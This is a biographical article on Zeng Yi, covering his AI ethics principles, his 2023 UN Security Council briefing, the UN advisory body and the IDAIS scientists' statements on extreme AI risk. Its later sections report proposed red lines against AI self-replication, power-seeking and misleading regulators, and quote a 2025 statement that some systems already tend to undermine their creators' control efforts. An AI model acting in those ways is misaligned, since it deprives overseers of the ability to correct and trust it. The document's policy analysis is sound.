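# Zeng Yi: his part in international AI safety dialogues and his stated positions

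## Who Zeng Yi is, and his work on AI ethics before 2023

Zeng Yi is a Chinese computer scientist and a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation. In English he usually signs as Yi Zeng, and at least one other AI safety researcher publishes under that name. He builds AI systems modelled on the brain. Since the late 2010s he has also drafted ethical principles for AI, advised the Chinese government on AI ethics and sat on expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization (WHO). Readers outside China mostly know him for his later work. He briefed the UN Security Council on AI in July 2023, joined the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI and became founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

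### From web search to brain-inspired AI

Zeng's first papers were about finding information on the web. The publication list in BrainCog's *Brain-inspired Artificial Intelligence*, on his laboratory's website, begins in 2008 with methods for organising and retrieving knowledge. For some years after that, he worked on refining search results to match a user's interests. His first listed work on the brain, in 2014, was a model of the shapes of neurons, and by 2016 he was publishing on a memory network patterned on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories.

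The main product of this work is BrainCog, a software platform that uses spiking neural networks, which his group described in the journal *Patterns* in 2023. Units in an ordinary neural network pass numbers to the next layer, whereas a spiking unit adds up incoming signals over time and fires a brief pulse once the sum crosses a threshold, roughly as a nerve cell does. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge describes the architecture as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Zeng therefore warns about advanced AI while trying to build it, though by a different route from the companies that train large language models.

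### His posts

Few of Zeng's biographies include dates. The Berggruen Institute's *Yi Zeng* covers his fellowship from 2018 to 2020, and the Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) lists his posts as of April 2025. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* has the longest list of posts.

| Post | Kind | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Academic | By 2019; still in April 2025 | Singapore Conference on AI |
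| Fellow, Berggruen China Center | Academic | 2018–2020 | Berggruen Institute |
| Director of the AI ethics centre, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Academic, at a government-backed institute | Around 2019 | Berggruen Institute |
| Board member, National Governance Committee for New Generation AI | Chinese state advisory | By 2019; still in April 2025 | Singapore Conference on AI |
| Board member, AI Ethics Sub-Committee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee | Chinese state advisory | Undated | Responsible AI UK |
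| Expert, UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group on the Ethics of AI | International | Listed in April 2025 | Singapore Conference on AI |
| Expert, WHO group on ethics and governance of AI for health | International | Listed in April 2025 | Singapore Conference on AI |

The National Governance Committee, part of the Ministry of Science and Technology, issued eight governance principles for AI in June 2019. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence names Zeng as one of the main drafters of the principles. He is therefore an adviser who helped write official wording, not an official himself. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that this role is common in China, where academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership.

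UNESCO convened its Ad Hoc Expert Group to draft a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and all 193 member states adopted the non-binding text in November 2021. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global AI governance* that fewer than a quarter of the signatories had since worked with UNESCO on the policy tools meant to implement it. Zeng also joined a second UNESCO group, on implementation, according to PhilPeople's *Yi Zeng*.

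### The Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019, with Zeng as lead drafter. Peking University, Tsinghua University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed them the same day, as did an industry alliance that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The technology news site TechNode (2019) counted the three companies as endorsers, but the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* names the alliance and not the individual companies. Zeng presented the principles partly as an overture to foreigners, and in China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) he spoke of a willingness to open a dialogue with international society.

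Seven of the fifteen principles concern research and development. Developers should serve human values and respect privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights. They should consider the legal and social effects of their products, keep making their systems more reliable and controllable, reduce bias, make systems easier to trace and audit, and share open platforms so that no one monopolises data. Three principles concern use. Users should know enough to run a system as its designers intended, and the people it affects should give informed consent, be able to revoke their data if something unexpected happens, and have access to training as AI changes their lives. The remaining principles concern governance. They include caution with applications that could have huge effects on employment, more detailed rules for particular fields, regular revision of those rules, and cooperation across borders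 to avoid a "malicious AI race".

The last governance principle, "Long-term Planning", is the most directly relevant to Zeng's later career. It covers the risks of AGI and of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It calls only for research on these risks to "be encouraged" and for "strategic designs" to "be considered" to keep AI beneficial in future. It does not describe the risks, set a point at which a developer would have to stop, or provide for a body to check. Still, 2019 was early for two leading Chinese universities to put their names to a text that mentioned superintelligence. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s.

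TechNode found the document bland on the surface but thought it moved the global discussion forward. Gabbott, in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, noted that China's use of AI surveillance against minorities shows how far the commitment to privacy and dignity is from being fully implemented. This is hardly a charge against Zeng personally, since he does not run the police and the principles had no legal force, but it does limit what anyone can infer from their wording. Zeng's own remedy was education. In remarks that China Daily reported in June 2019, he said that many AI engineers have no training in judging the long-term social effects of what they make, and that teaching developers and the public would help put principles into practice. Education might well help with careless engineers, but it would do little where the state itself is the user.

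The national committee's principles followed within weeks and cover similar ground. Both texts call for international dialogue, but only the committee's adds the condition, in DigiChina's *Translation*, "with full respect for each country's principles and practices for AI governance". Zeng later led work on principles on AI for children and, in 2022, on AI and climate action. He also ran Linking AI Principles, a database that compares more than a hundred sets of AI principles from around the world.

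### The 2020 paper on cross-cultural cooperation

Zeng is a co-author of *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020), which offers one answer to why China and the West trust each other so little even though so many documents share a vocabulary. The paper drew on a July 2019 workshop that brought together scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions. Zeng is the fourth of five authors, and the first two contributed equally, so the paper is better evidence of what he was ready to endorse than of what he wrote.

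The paper's main claim is that misunderstandings between cultures do more to undermine trust, relative to fundamental disagreements, "than is often supposed". The authors do not quantify this or say that misunderstanding is the larger factor. They expect deep disagreement to remain over the relation between the individual and the state, and over how closely the civilian and military sectors should mix.

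Their best example is a mistranslation of China's 2017 AI plan, which spoke of becoming "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English versions turned this into "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, then told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would dominate the industry. Western writers also tended to describe China's social credit system as a single score for every citizen, when it was a patchwork of separate schemes. Many people believed that China cares little for data privacy, although its government had banned about a hundred apps for privacy violations in 2019. These errors are real, but it is harder to say whether a correct translation would have made American officials trust China any more, and the authors offer no evidence on it. They also cite the overlap between the Beijing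 AI Principles and foreign texts as a sign of common ground. This is a little circular, since their co-author had drafted the Beijing text with an international audience in mind.

The paper also argues that people who truly disagree about the reasons for a rule can still agree on the rule itself, which the philosopher John Rawls called overlapping consensus. Buddhist and Western thinkers can support the same human rights on quite different grounds. Some philosophers object that norms reached this way are too "thin" to have any content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is sturdier when several traditions each have their own reasons to hold it. This is a fair reply about justification, but a well-justified norm can still fail to bind. One of their examples of agreement without shared values is the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state had joined.

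Nor did the authors want global rules for everything. They thought that health care could vary by region, while military uses such as automated targeting needed international agreement, because machines could escalate a conflict faster than people could judge it. What they proposed was mostly work for academics:

- joint research on where global agreement is needed and where claimed differences in values hold up
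- good translations of key documents in both directions
- major AI conferences that move between continents
- exchange programmes for doctoral students and postdocs, with easier visas

The hope behind this is that experts can keep talking when their governments cannot. Diplomats call such talks Track II dialogue, in which experts from different countries meet without formally representing their governments. They can suggest ideas that no minister could yet put forward, and report what they hear to people in power. Their agreements do not bind any state. ÓhÉigeartaigh gave Gabbott the standard precedent, the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists kept meeting through the Cold War. The format suits Zeng, who holds a university chair and sits on a ministry's committee.

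### Objections to the paper

Only one published critic in this debate names the paper. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) lists it among twelve works that treat culture as something to manage within a ready-made ethical scheme, and argues that values often emerge from the encounter between cultures. The criticism is brief and not very fair, because the 2020 paper calls for scholars from different cultures to work out shared visions of the future together, which is close to what Younas recommends. Younas also relies on Zeng's database to show that AI principles converge.

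Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, do not discuss the paper, but their work bears more directly on its argument. They compared the Chinese national principles that Zeng helped to draft with the European Union's guidelines. Both include privacy, but in the European text this means protection from companies and the state, while in China it means protection from companies and criminals, and the state keeps full access. The European wording is also stronger. European developers "must" be fair, while Chinese developers should remove discrimination as far as possible. A count of shared words therefore overstates agreement. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues had conceded that countries may interpret the same principle differently, but they treated this mainly as one more source of misunderstanding. On state access to data, the two sides may understand each other and still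 disagree. Fung and Etienne still recommend that countries adopt both sets of guidelines together.

The more damaging objection is about power. Roberts and colleagues say the main barriers are weak international institutions and competition between states that see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, with no higher authority to enforce an agreement. Chatham House (2026), the London think tank, goes further, arguing that the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation and that neither better summits nor clearer principles will change this. The 2020 paper left most of these problems to further research, and events since then have made that omission look more serious.

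Part of the original claim still holds. Roberts and colleagues themselves say that talk of an arms race erodes trust, and such talk can rest on misreadings. Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, found 205 mentions of China in the full report of an American national security commission on AI. Only one of the Chinese national documents they studied mentioned America, and it did so eight times. However, a government can compete hard without naming its rival in its documents.

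### Alignment and existential risk

Near its end, the 2020 paper discusses superintelligence. It says that if such systems are possible, a central task will be alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human intentions and values. That would make worldwide agreement on shared values far more urgent. Yet a few pages earlier, the paper says that agreement on practical norms may matter much more than agreement on fundamental values. The two positions are perhaps compatible if ordinary AI needs only working rules and superintelligence needs shared values, but the paper does not explain how they fit together. Zeng later developed his own theory of alignment.

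In a June 2023 essay, available on the website of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, Zeng discussed existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Writers on AI usually connect this risk with superintelligence, and Zeng granted that a far more intelligent system might see people as ants and compete with them for resources. But he thought the danger from existing kinds of AI was more pressing. In his view, these systems process information without understanding it. They do not know what a human being or death is, so they could take a lethal step without realizing it, perhaps too quickly for people to notice. They could also inflame hostility between people or serve as autonomous weapons. He wrote that humanity might still be able to deal with superintelligence if research on avoiding its dangers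 began immediately.

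## At the United Nations, 2023–2024

### Two open letters

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Zeng signed it, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements on AI risk published by MIRI, a Californian research institute.

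Within days he and three colleagues were also asking people in China what they thought of it. Their anonymous online questionnaire, which they wrote up in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), had drawn 566 responses by 4 April. About 27% of respondents supported the pause and another 6% wanted to halt research on all large models, while 31% were opposed and 30% thought a pause would achieve nothing. But 91% wanted a mandatory ethics and safety framework for every large model used in social services. Even among people who worked on large models, 46% of whom opposed the pause, 81% wanted the framework. Zeng and his colleagues took this to mean that practitioners see such frameworks as the real solution. That is a lot to infer from these numbers. The respondents were unlikely to represent the country, since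 92% already knew about large models, and a framework is easy to support when its requirements are unspecified.

At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode counted more than 370 early signatories, three of them Chinese: Zeng, and Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University. The Center for AI Safety lists Zeng with his post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so the signature is his. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, says the statement's prominent Chinese signatories helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one that ranked below economic growth.

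Zeng gave his reasons in the June 2023 essay, which ran in the newspaper Global Times and on the website of his International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. He wrote that pandemics, nuclear war and AI belong together because all three are hard to predict, concern everyone and can kill on a vast scale. He argued that developers were racing each other while work on safety was "stretched thin", that the public had a right to know the risks, and that developers had a duty to reduce them as far as they could. He insisted that the signatories of both letters wanted steady development and did not want to impede AI. That is accurate for the extinction statement, but he understated the first letter's central demand, which was to stop for six months. He admitted that only a minority had signed and expected the majority to follow. He also called for extreme stress tests of AI systems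 and for a Global AI Safety Committee with every country taking part, but did not say what powers the committee would have.

### The briefing of 18 July 2023

Six weeks later, Zeng briefed the UN Security Council at its first debate on AI. Britain, which held the Council's presidency that month, had called the debate. The other outside expert to give a briefing was Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Zeng said that he was offering his "personal view".

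Several versions of his speech exist. His own text, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security*, warns of AI "replacing" humankind as well as causing its extinction, and MIRI quotes that wording. In the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), the sentence mentions only extinction. The UN press summary has a third version. The quotations below come from the official record.

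Zeng began with peaceful uses of AI. He said that most work on AI for the UN's development goals went to education and health care, and very little to biodiversity, climate or peace. He said AI could help countries detect disinformation, clear up misunderstandings and defend their networks. His group had built a program that looks for common features among UNESCO World Heritage Sites.

He then repeated the claim from his June essay on which most of his warnings rest. Current AI systems, including generative ones, process information but "have no real understanding and are therefore not truly intelligent". People therefore cannot trust them as responsible agents in making decisions. From this he drew three limits:

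- AI should not directly make life-and-death decisions, a point he thought clear even though states had not agreed on what to do about lethal autonomous weapons.
- It should not automate diplomacy, least of all negotiations between countries, because it might exploit and amplify human deception and distrust.
- It should never pass as human. Zeng called it misleading for chatbots to write "I think" or "I suggest" when there is no "I" in the model. Switzerland's ambassador quoted this part of the speech with approval later in the debate.

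He asked that human control of weapons be "adequate, effective and responsible", and gave the example of cognitive overload. An operator who must approve more machine recommendations than anyone could take in is only nominally in control, so requiring human approval is not enough. He also wanted to stop AI-enabled weapons from spreading, and said that humans should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had made a similar request about nuclear weapons earlier in the meeting.

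Zeng told the Council, "Both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of causing human extinction". Repeating a point from his essay, he said that in the near term people have found no way to protect themselves from AI that does not know what life and death are but exploits human weaknesses. In the long term, he said, the risk is that nobody has yet given a superintelligence "practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and finding a solution may take decades. He added that people might have to change how they treat one another and other species, an idea he later built into his theory of alignment.

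He ended by proposing that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security, because experts could work more flexibly than diplomats and agree more easily on scientific questions. He also proposed that the UN play the central role in setting up a worldwide framework for AI development and governance.

### Does the danger depend on a lack of understanding?

A system can exploit people without understanding them. An algorithm that ranks posts by how long they hold users' attention will promote whatever makes people angry, though it has no concept of anger. Guterres reminded the Council that people now use social media platforms, built to connect them, to incite hatred. So Zeng's near-term mechanism is real, but it does not depend on AI lacking understanding. A system that understood people well would probably manipulate them better. In his account, this lack of understanding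 matters because the machine cannot notice that it is doing something terrible and stop. That removes a possible safeguard, though perhaps a weak one, since people who understand death still start wars.

The step from harm to extinction is weaker. Disinformation could bring two nuclear powers closer to war, and autonomous weapons could kill a great many people, but Zeng did not explain how either would kill everyone. His near-term argument supports a warning of catastrophe much better than a warning of extinction.

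The long-term argument depends almost entirely on a superintelligence's goals, since it would surely know what death is. Zeng left out a premise, because a powerful system with no reason to protect people might simply leave them alone. He comes closer to supplying one in his June essay when he mentions competition for resources, which could lead a system to harm people without hostility, as builders destroy ants' nests without hating ants. A sceptic can reply that engineers choose what they train a system to pursue, so nobody should have to give it reasons afterwards. That reply works only if training reliably produces the goals that engineers intended, which is the alignment problem.

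Zeng's argument about trust does need the claim, but the claim supports it less than he suggests. Pilots rely on autopilots, which understand nothing, because engineers have tested them thoroughly for a narrow task. And nobody would trust a swindler to negotiate a treaty, however well he understood the other side. People need a decision-maker to be reliable, and they need someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. Zeng could have defended all of his limits on those grounds.

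Research since the speech also makes "no real understanding" look too sweeping. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced what happened inside a model when they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated a representation of Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When they replaced Texas with California inside the model, the answer changed to Sacramento. This looks like simple reasoning about places rather than recall of a memorised sentence. However, Mancoridis and colleagues, in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), found that models often defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it in ways that a person who grasped the definition would not. Both teams studied models that are now well behind the best ones. Their results suggest that models have a working but uneven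 grasp of facts and concepts. They do not settle whether a model could understand death in the sense Zeng seems to have in mind, which may require a self with something to lose, but a system could be dangerous or useful without that kind of understanding.

### Jack Clark and Zhang Jun

Clark, who spoke just before Zeng, also thought that nobody should rely on current systems too readily, but his reason was that developers do not understand what they have made. He compared them to people building engines without knowing the science of combustion. Systems could therefore behave in ways that no one had noticed before release, and a model that helps biologists might also help someone make a biological weapon. This is a stronger reason for caution than Zeng's, because it holds however much the models themselves understand.

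Clark, who did not mention extinction, spoke mainly about the power of the few companies with enough computers, data and money to build advanced systems. Zeng did not mention companies at all. Clark said governments had no standard way of testing those systems, which gave companies an information advantage and could lead to regulatory capture, where an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. He wanted governments to develop reliable tests first, and warned against starting with "grand policy ideas" that no measurements support.

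Clark's warning is a fair challenge to Zeng's call for a global framework, which Zeng barely described. But Zeng was more specific than Clark about whether a state should let an AI system choose targets, a question that testing the system's abilities cannot settle. Clark also had a stake, since his company builds the systems that governments would test, although his proposal would have constrained the company.

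China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke later in the debate and shared several of Zeng's positions. He supported a central coordinating role for the UN, opposed autonomous killing by machines, and wanted humankind to be able to press "the pause button at critical moments". Zeng closed by invoking "a shared future for all", and Zhang similarly spoke of "a community of a shared future for humankind", a slogan of President Xi Jinping's foreign policy.

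But Zhang made points that Zeng did not. He wanted each country to be free to govern AI according to its own national conditions, accused certain developed countries of seeking "technological hegemony" and forming "exclusive small clubs", and promoted Xi's Global Security Initiative. He never spoke of extinction or superintelligence, and came closest when he warned of AI running away "like a wild horse". Zeng's description of his speech as a personal view is therefore believable on existential risk, but on the role of the UN it is hard to tell his view from his government's. Zhang thanked Zeng for his briefing and suggested that the Council could study the use of AI in conflicts, but he did not take up the working group.

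### The High-level Advisory Body on AI

At the same meeting, Guterres announced that he was convening a board of experts to set out options for governing AI worldwide. This board, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, began work on 26 October 2023 for a twelve-month term. According to the UN, its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. Zeng and the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan were both members. Members from companies included Mira Murati, then at OpenAI, and James Manyika of Google, who co-chaired the body and had also signed the extinction statement. All members served in a personal capacity.

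Their final report, the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), appeared on 19 September 2024. It expresses a majority consensus, and the members state that nobody should expect each of them to endorse every point, so none of it is evidence of what Zeng alone believes. Its starting point is that global governance of AI is not yet global. Of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the G7 ministers' statement and the declaration from Britain's 2023 safety summit, seven countries had joined all and 118 had joined none. The members made seven recommendations:

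- an independent scientific panel to report every year on what AI can do, its risks and what remains uncertain
- a policy dialogue twice a year between governments and other interested parties
- an exchange where standards bodies and companies could agree on definitions and find gaps
- a network of centres offering training, computing power and data
- a global fund for countries that cannot pay for these things themselves
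- common principles for governing the data used to train AI
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate the rest

The members did not recommend a new international agency, although their mandate had asked them to consider one. They wrote that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to verify and enforce rules, and that governments did not much want an expensive new organisation. They named developments that might change this, including AI systems that nobody could control and signs of superintelligence, which they did not see in the systems of 2024. They also conceded that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late.

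Some of this is close to Zeng's briefing. The members wrote that states should not automate decisions to kill, and they urged governments to complete a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They wrote far less about extinction. Their report deals with near-term opportunities and risks, and mentions extinction as a fear of some of the people consulted, with a footnote to the statement that Zeng had signed. A poll of 348 experts from 68 countries, run for the body in May 2024, found similar priorities. About 78% were concerned or very concerned that AI would do more damage to reliable information over the next 18 months, but fewer than half said the same of AI acting autonomously in ways nobody intended. The 18-month horizon may explain part of the gap. The experts' main worry was still close to Zeng's near-term one, that AI would exploit and worsen human hostility and misunderstanding.

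While he sat on the body, Zeng spoke mostly about international cooperation. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China on helping countries build their AI capacity. Zeng called it a key attempt to fill a global gap, Zhao (2024) reported in *UN adopts China-proposed AI resolution, expert calls it key global attempt* for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. At a seminar in Beijing that September, he argued that countries pursue AI safety because each faces risks it cannot fully foresee, and that they are not competing for influence, according to China Daily's *Zeng Yi* (2024).

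*Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2024), the text of his seminar speech, is more political than his briefing in New York. He criticised the "small yard and high fence", American officials' phrase for their controls on technology exports, and wanted the UN to be "the main channel" for a global framework. He also repeated his earlier views that AI systems are "fundamentally information-processing systems" and that no country can make its AI absolutely safe. He still said that governments should plan together for catastrophic or existential risks, even though he was speaking to a Chinese audience at an event devoted to one of Beijing's diplomatic slogans.

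By October 2025 he was describing a more modest role for the UN. He said in CGTN's *Expert* (2025) that no one platform could solve every problem. Groups such as the G20 and BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies, would deal with their own challenges, and the UN would inspire and connect them. This is close to the networked system the advisory body had proposed.

### What the UN did next

Two of the seven recommendations led to new bodies. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that in August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, along with a policy forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel issued its first report on 1 July 2026. According to Fudan University, its two Chinese members are Jian Wang and Haitao Song, so Zeng does not sit on it.

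The Security Council has not created the working group that he suggested, but it has continued to discuss AI. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that it held another high-level debate in September 2025, where the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi gave briefings and Guterres again called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement promising to keep following the subject. The Stimson Center notes that the statement's careful wording reflects a division among UN members over whether the Council should have any part in governing AI.

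Brazil had raised that objection in 2023. Its ambassador told the Council that AI was mostly a civilian technology and that the General Assembly, where every country has a seat, was a better place for long-term discussion. Discussion of military AI has since moved somewhat toward the Assembly. In June 2026 governments met in Geneva under a General Assembly resolution. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting as the first UN gathering on the subject.

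Zeng's diagnosis has held up better than his remedy. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published after an informal Council dialogue on AI in September 2026, lists the lack of structured access to technical expertise first among the Council's weaknesses. Security Council Report (2026), an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, has recommended an Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security, which is close to what Zeng proposed three years earlier. Zeng had expected experts to agree more easily than diplomats, but the permanent members would first have to consent to a dedicated body, and the NYU Center finds no consensus among them for one. It expects those developing military AI to resist rules on it.

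## Joint statements and dialogues with Western scientists, 2023–2026

Scientists did come to agree outside the UN, as Zeng had expected. Between October 2023 and September 2024, he signed three joint statements on extreme AI risks from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Across the three statements, the signatories asked governments for far more than the working group he had suggested in New York.

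### How the dialogues work

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop the meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has hosted the series since. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the forum began as a project of FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, and became independent in the second half of 2024.

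The scientists first discuss the issues among themselves and write a statement, then present it to politicians, officials and executives. In Beijing in March 2024, they spent their second day with senior Chinese officials and company heads, and *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials were enthusiastic. In Venice that September, the audience included former heads of state. Some members of these audiences also signed the statements. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed in Venice, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed in both cities. The chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, so a few of the people who would have to follow the rules had accepted them in principle.

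How the audiences used the statements is less clear. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used them in making policy, but he is one of the conveners. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists the first two statements among those that informed later official negotiations, though a statement can inform a negotiation without changing its result.

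The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* cover the first four meetings.

| Meeting | Date | Hosts and partners | Did Zeng sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Yes |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Yes |
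| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Yes |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Not on the list |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Unconfirmed |

### Oxford and Beijing

The Oxford signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". Their statement, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), opens with a call for coordinated global action on safety research and governance, but most of its specific requests concern national law. The signatories called on governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres and to require independent audits of the leading developers. They also called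 on those developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

The signatories also wanted red lines, meaning things AI systems must never do, or developers must never build, whatever the benefit. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with all its copies. This would be very hard with an open-source model, which anyone can download and run privately. The signatories asked governments to develop the capacity for such shutdowns but did not explain how.

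Nor did they say where the lines should be. The Beijing signatories did, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with a list that they expected to extend:

- AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help.
- They must not take steps that unduly increase their own power and influence.
- They must not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
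- They must not be able to carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
- They must not be able to consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could or would cross any of the other lines.

Regulators could not apply this list as written, because nobody has defined "unduly" or "substantially". The signatories knew this and asked for workable tests before any system came close to a red line. They put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They also wanted access to global markets to depend on whether an international audit found that a country's rules met a common standard.

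That last proposal is in slight tension with Zeng's criticism of American technology controls six months later, since the proposal and the controls both use access as leverage. He could answer that an international audit would hold every country to the same standard, while the United States sets its export controls alone.

### Venice

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) borrows the term "public good" from economics. A public good benefits everyone regardless of who pays for it, so each country is tempted to leave the cost to others. The signatories therefore wanted states to cooperate scientifically on safety, separately from their competition over AI capabilities. They proposed three kinds of work.

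For emergency preparedness, each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI accidents. These authorities would agree on how to register models, report incidents and set tripwires, and would draw up a joint plan for a disaster. An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that every state adopted at least a minimum set of measures.

Safety assurance would begin with early-warning thresholds, ability levels at which a model might be close to a red line. Weaker models would need only limited tests. The developer of a stronger model would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that convinces other scientists the design is safe, as engineers do in other dangerous industries. Independent auditors would examine it, and monitoring would continue after release. This is compatible with Zeng's view that nobody can make AI absolutely safe, because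 a safety case requires high confidence, not certainty.

Verification means checking whether a developer, or another state, is telling the truth about its safety measures. The signatories mentioned outside audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. If two governments distrust each other, the rest of the statement depends on verification, which was also its least developed part. The signatories proposed international funds for the research and wrote only that such methods might one day let states check each other's claims.

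In Venice, Zeng called for an international body that might eventually help verify and enforce rules, with loss of market access as a possible penalty. Eleven days later, the UN advisory body published its final report, which did not recommend such an agency. Both texts are compromises, but Zeng was evidently willing to support stronger institutions than his UN colleagues thought governments would accept.

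### Shanghai and London

Zeng's name is not among the signatories of the Shanghai statement of July 2025. The statement said that some AI systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". This comes close to the fifth Beijing red line, which scientists had drawn sixteen months earlier.

Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four conveners as participants in the London meeting but does not specify whether Zeng took part or signed. The meeting focused on misuse. Its statement, printed in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), warned that people with very limited means would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate,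 and called for a legal agreement requiring tests before the most capable models are released.

### Two public calls in 2025

In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, the French version of the call, urges governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. The organisers did not endorse a particular list of red lines, but their examples include letting AI launch nuclear weapons and letting it pass as human, both of which Zeng had raised at the Security Council.

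Zeng and his institute in Beijing both signed. He commented that red lines need "unity of knowing and acting, both from human and from AI". The idea comes from the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, who held that nobody truly knows what is right without also doing it. It is a clear enough criticism of governments that sign declarations and then do little, but how it applies to AI is less clear, since Zeng thinks current systems cannot really know good from evil.

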